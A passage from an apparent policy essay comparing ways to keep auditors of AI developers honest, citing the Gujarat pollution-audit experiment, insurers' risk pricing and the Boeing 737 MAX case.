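| A developers' mutual | Complete, since developers own it | Strong for staff on loan | Complete | Weak |

No candidate is free of all four pressures, and removing one can increase another. Moving an institute's funding from taxpayers to developers' fees would make it less dependent on the yearly budget but more dependent on five companies. Government money doesn't guarantee honest reports either. After Hurricane Sandy, someone rewrote an engineer's report on a flooded house even though federal funds would have covered the claim.

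Random assignment, payment from a common fund and backchecks have the best evidence, because the Gujarat experiment tested them together and measured the effect on pollution as well as on reports. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts support one another. If companies still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks, and if nobody checked, a company could pay an assigned auditor on the side. A state that adopted only the common fund could not count on the same result. All three would suit IVOs or contractors best, but a single public agency could still assign its own staff to developers at random and have a separate team repeat some of their work.

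The evidence that assessors judge risk better when they bear losses themselves is mixed. Insurers with their own money at risk were more accurate about nuclear accidents than the official estimate, but they hardly priced terrorism before 2001.

None of these studies tested whether publishing reasons makes assessors more honest. The 737 MAX case suggests that a written record would help, since the committee had to use internal documents, interviews and whistleblowers to reconstruct what Boeing's representatives knew. An underwriter could publish each premium with a short explanation and send the confidential evidence to an inspector general. If a manager overruled the technical staff, both grades could go in the same file, with the manager's name and reasons.
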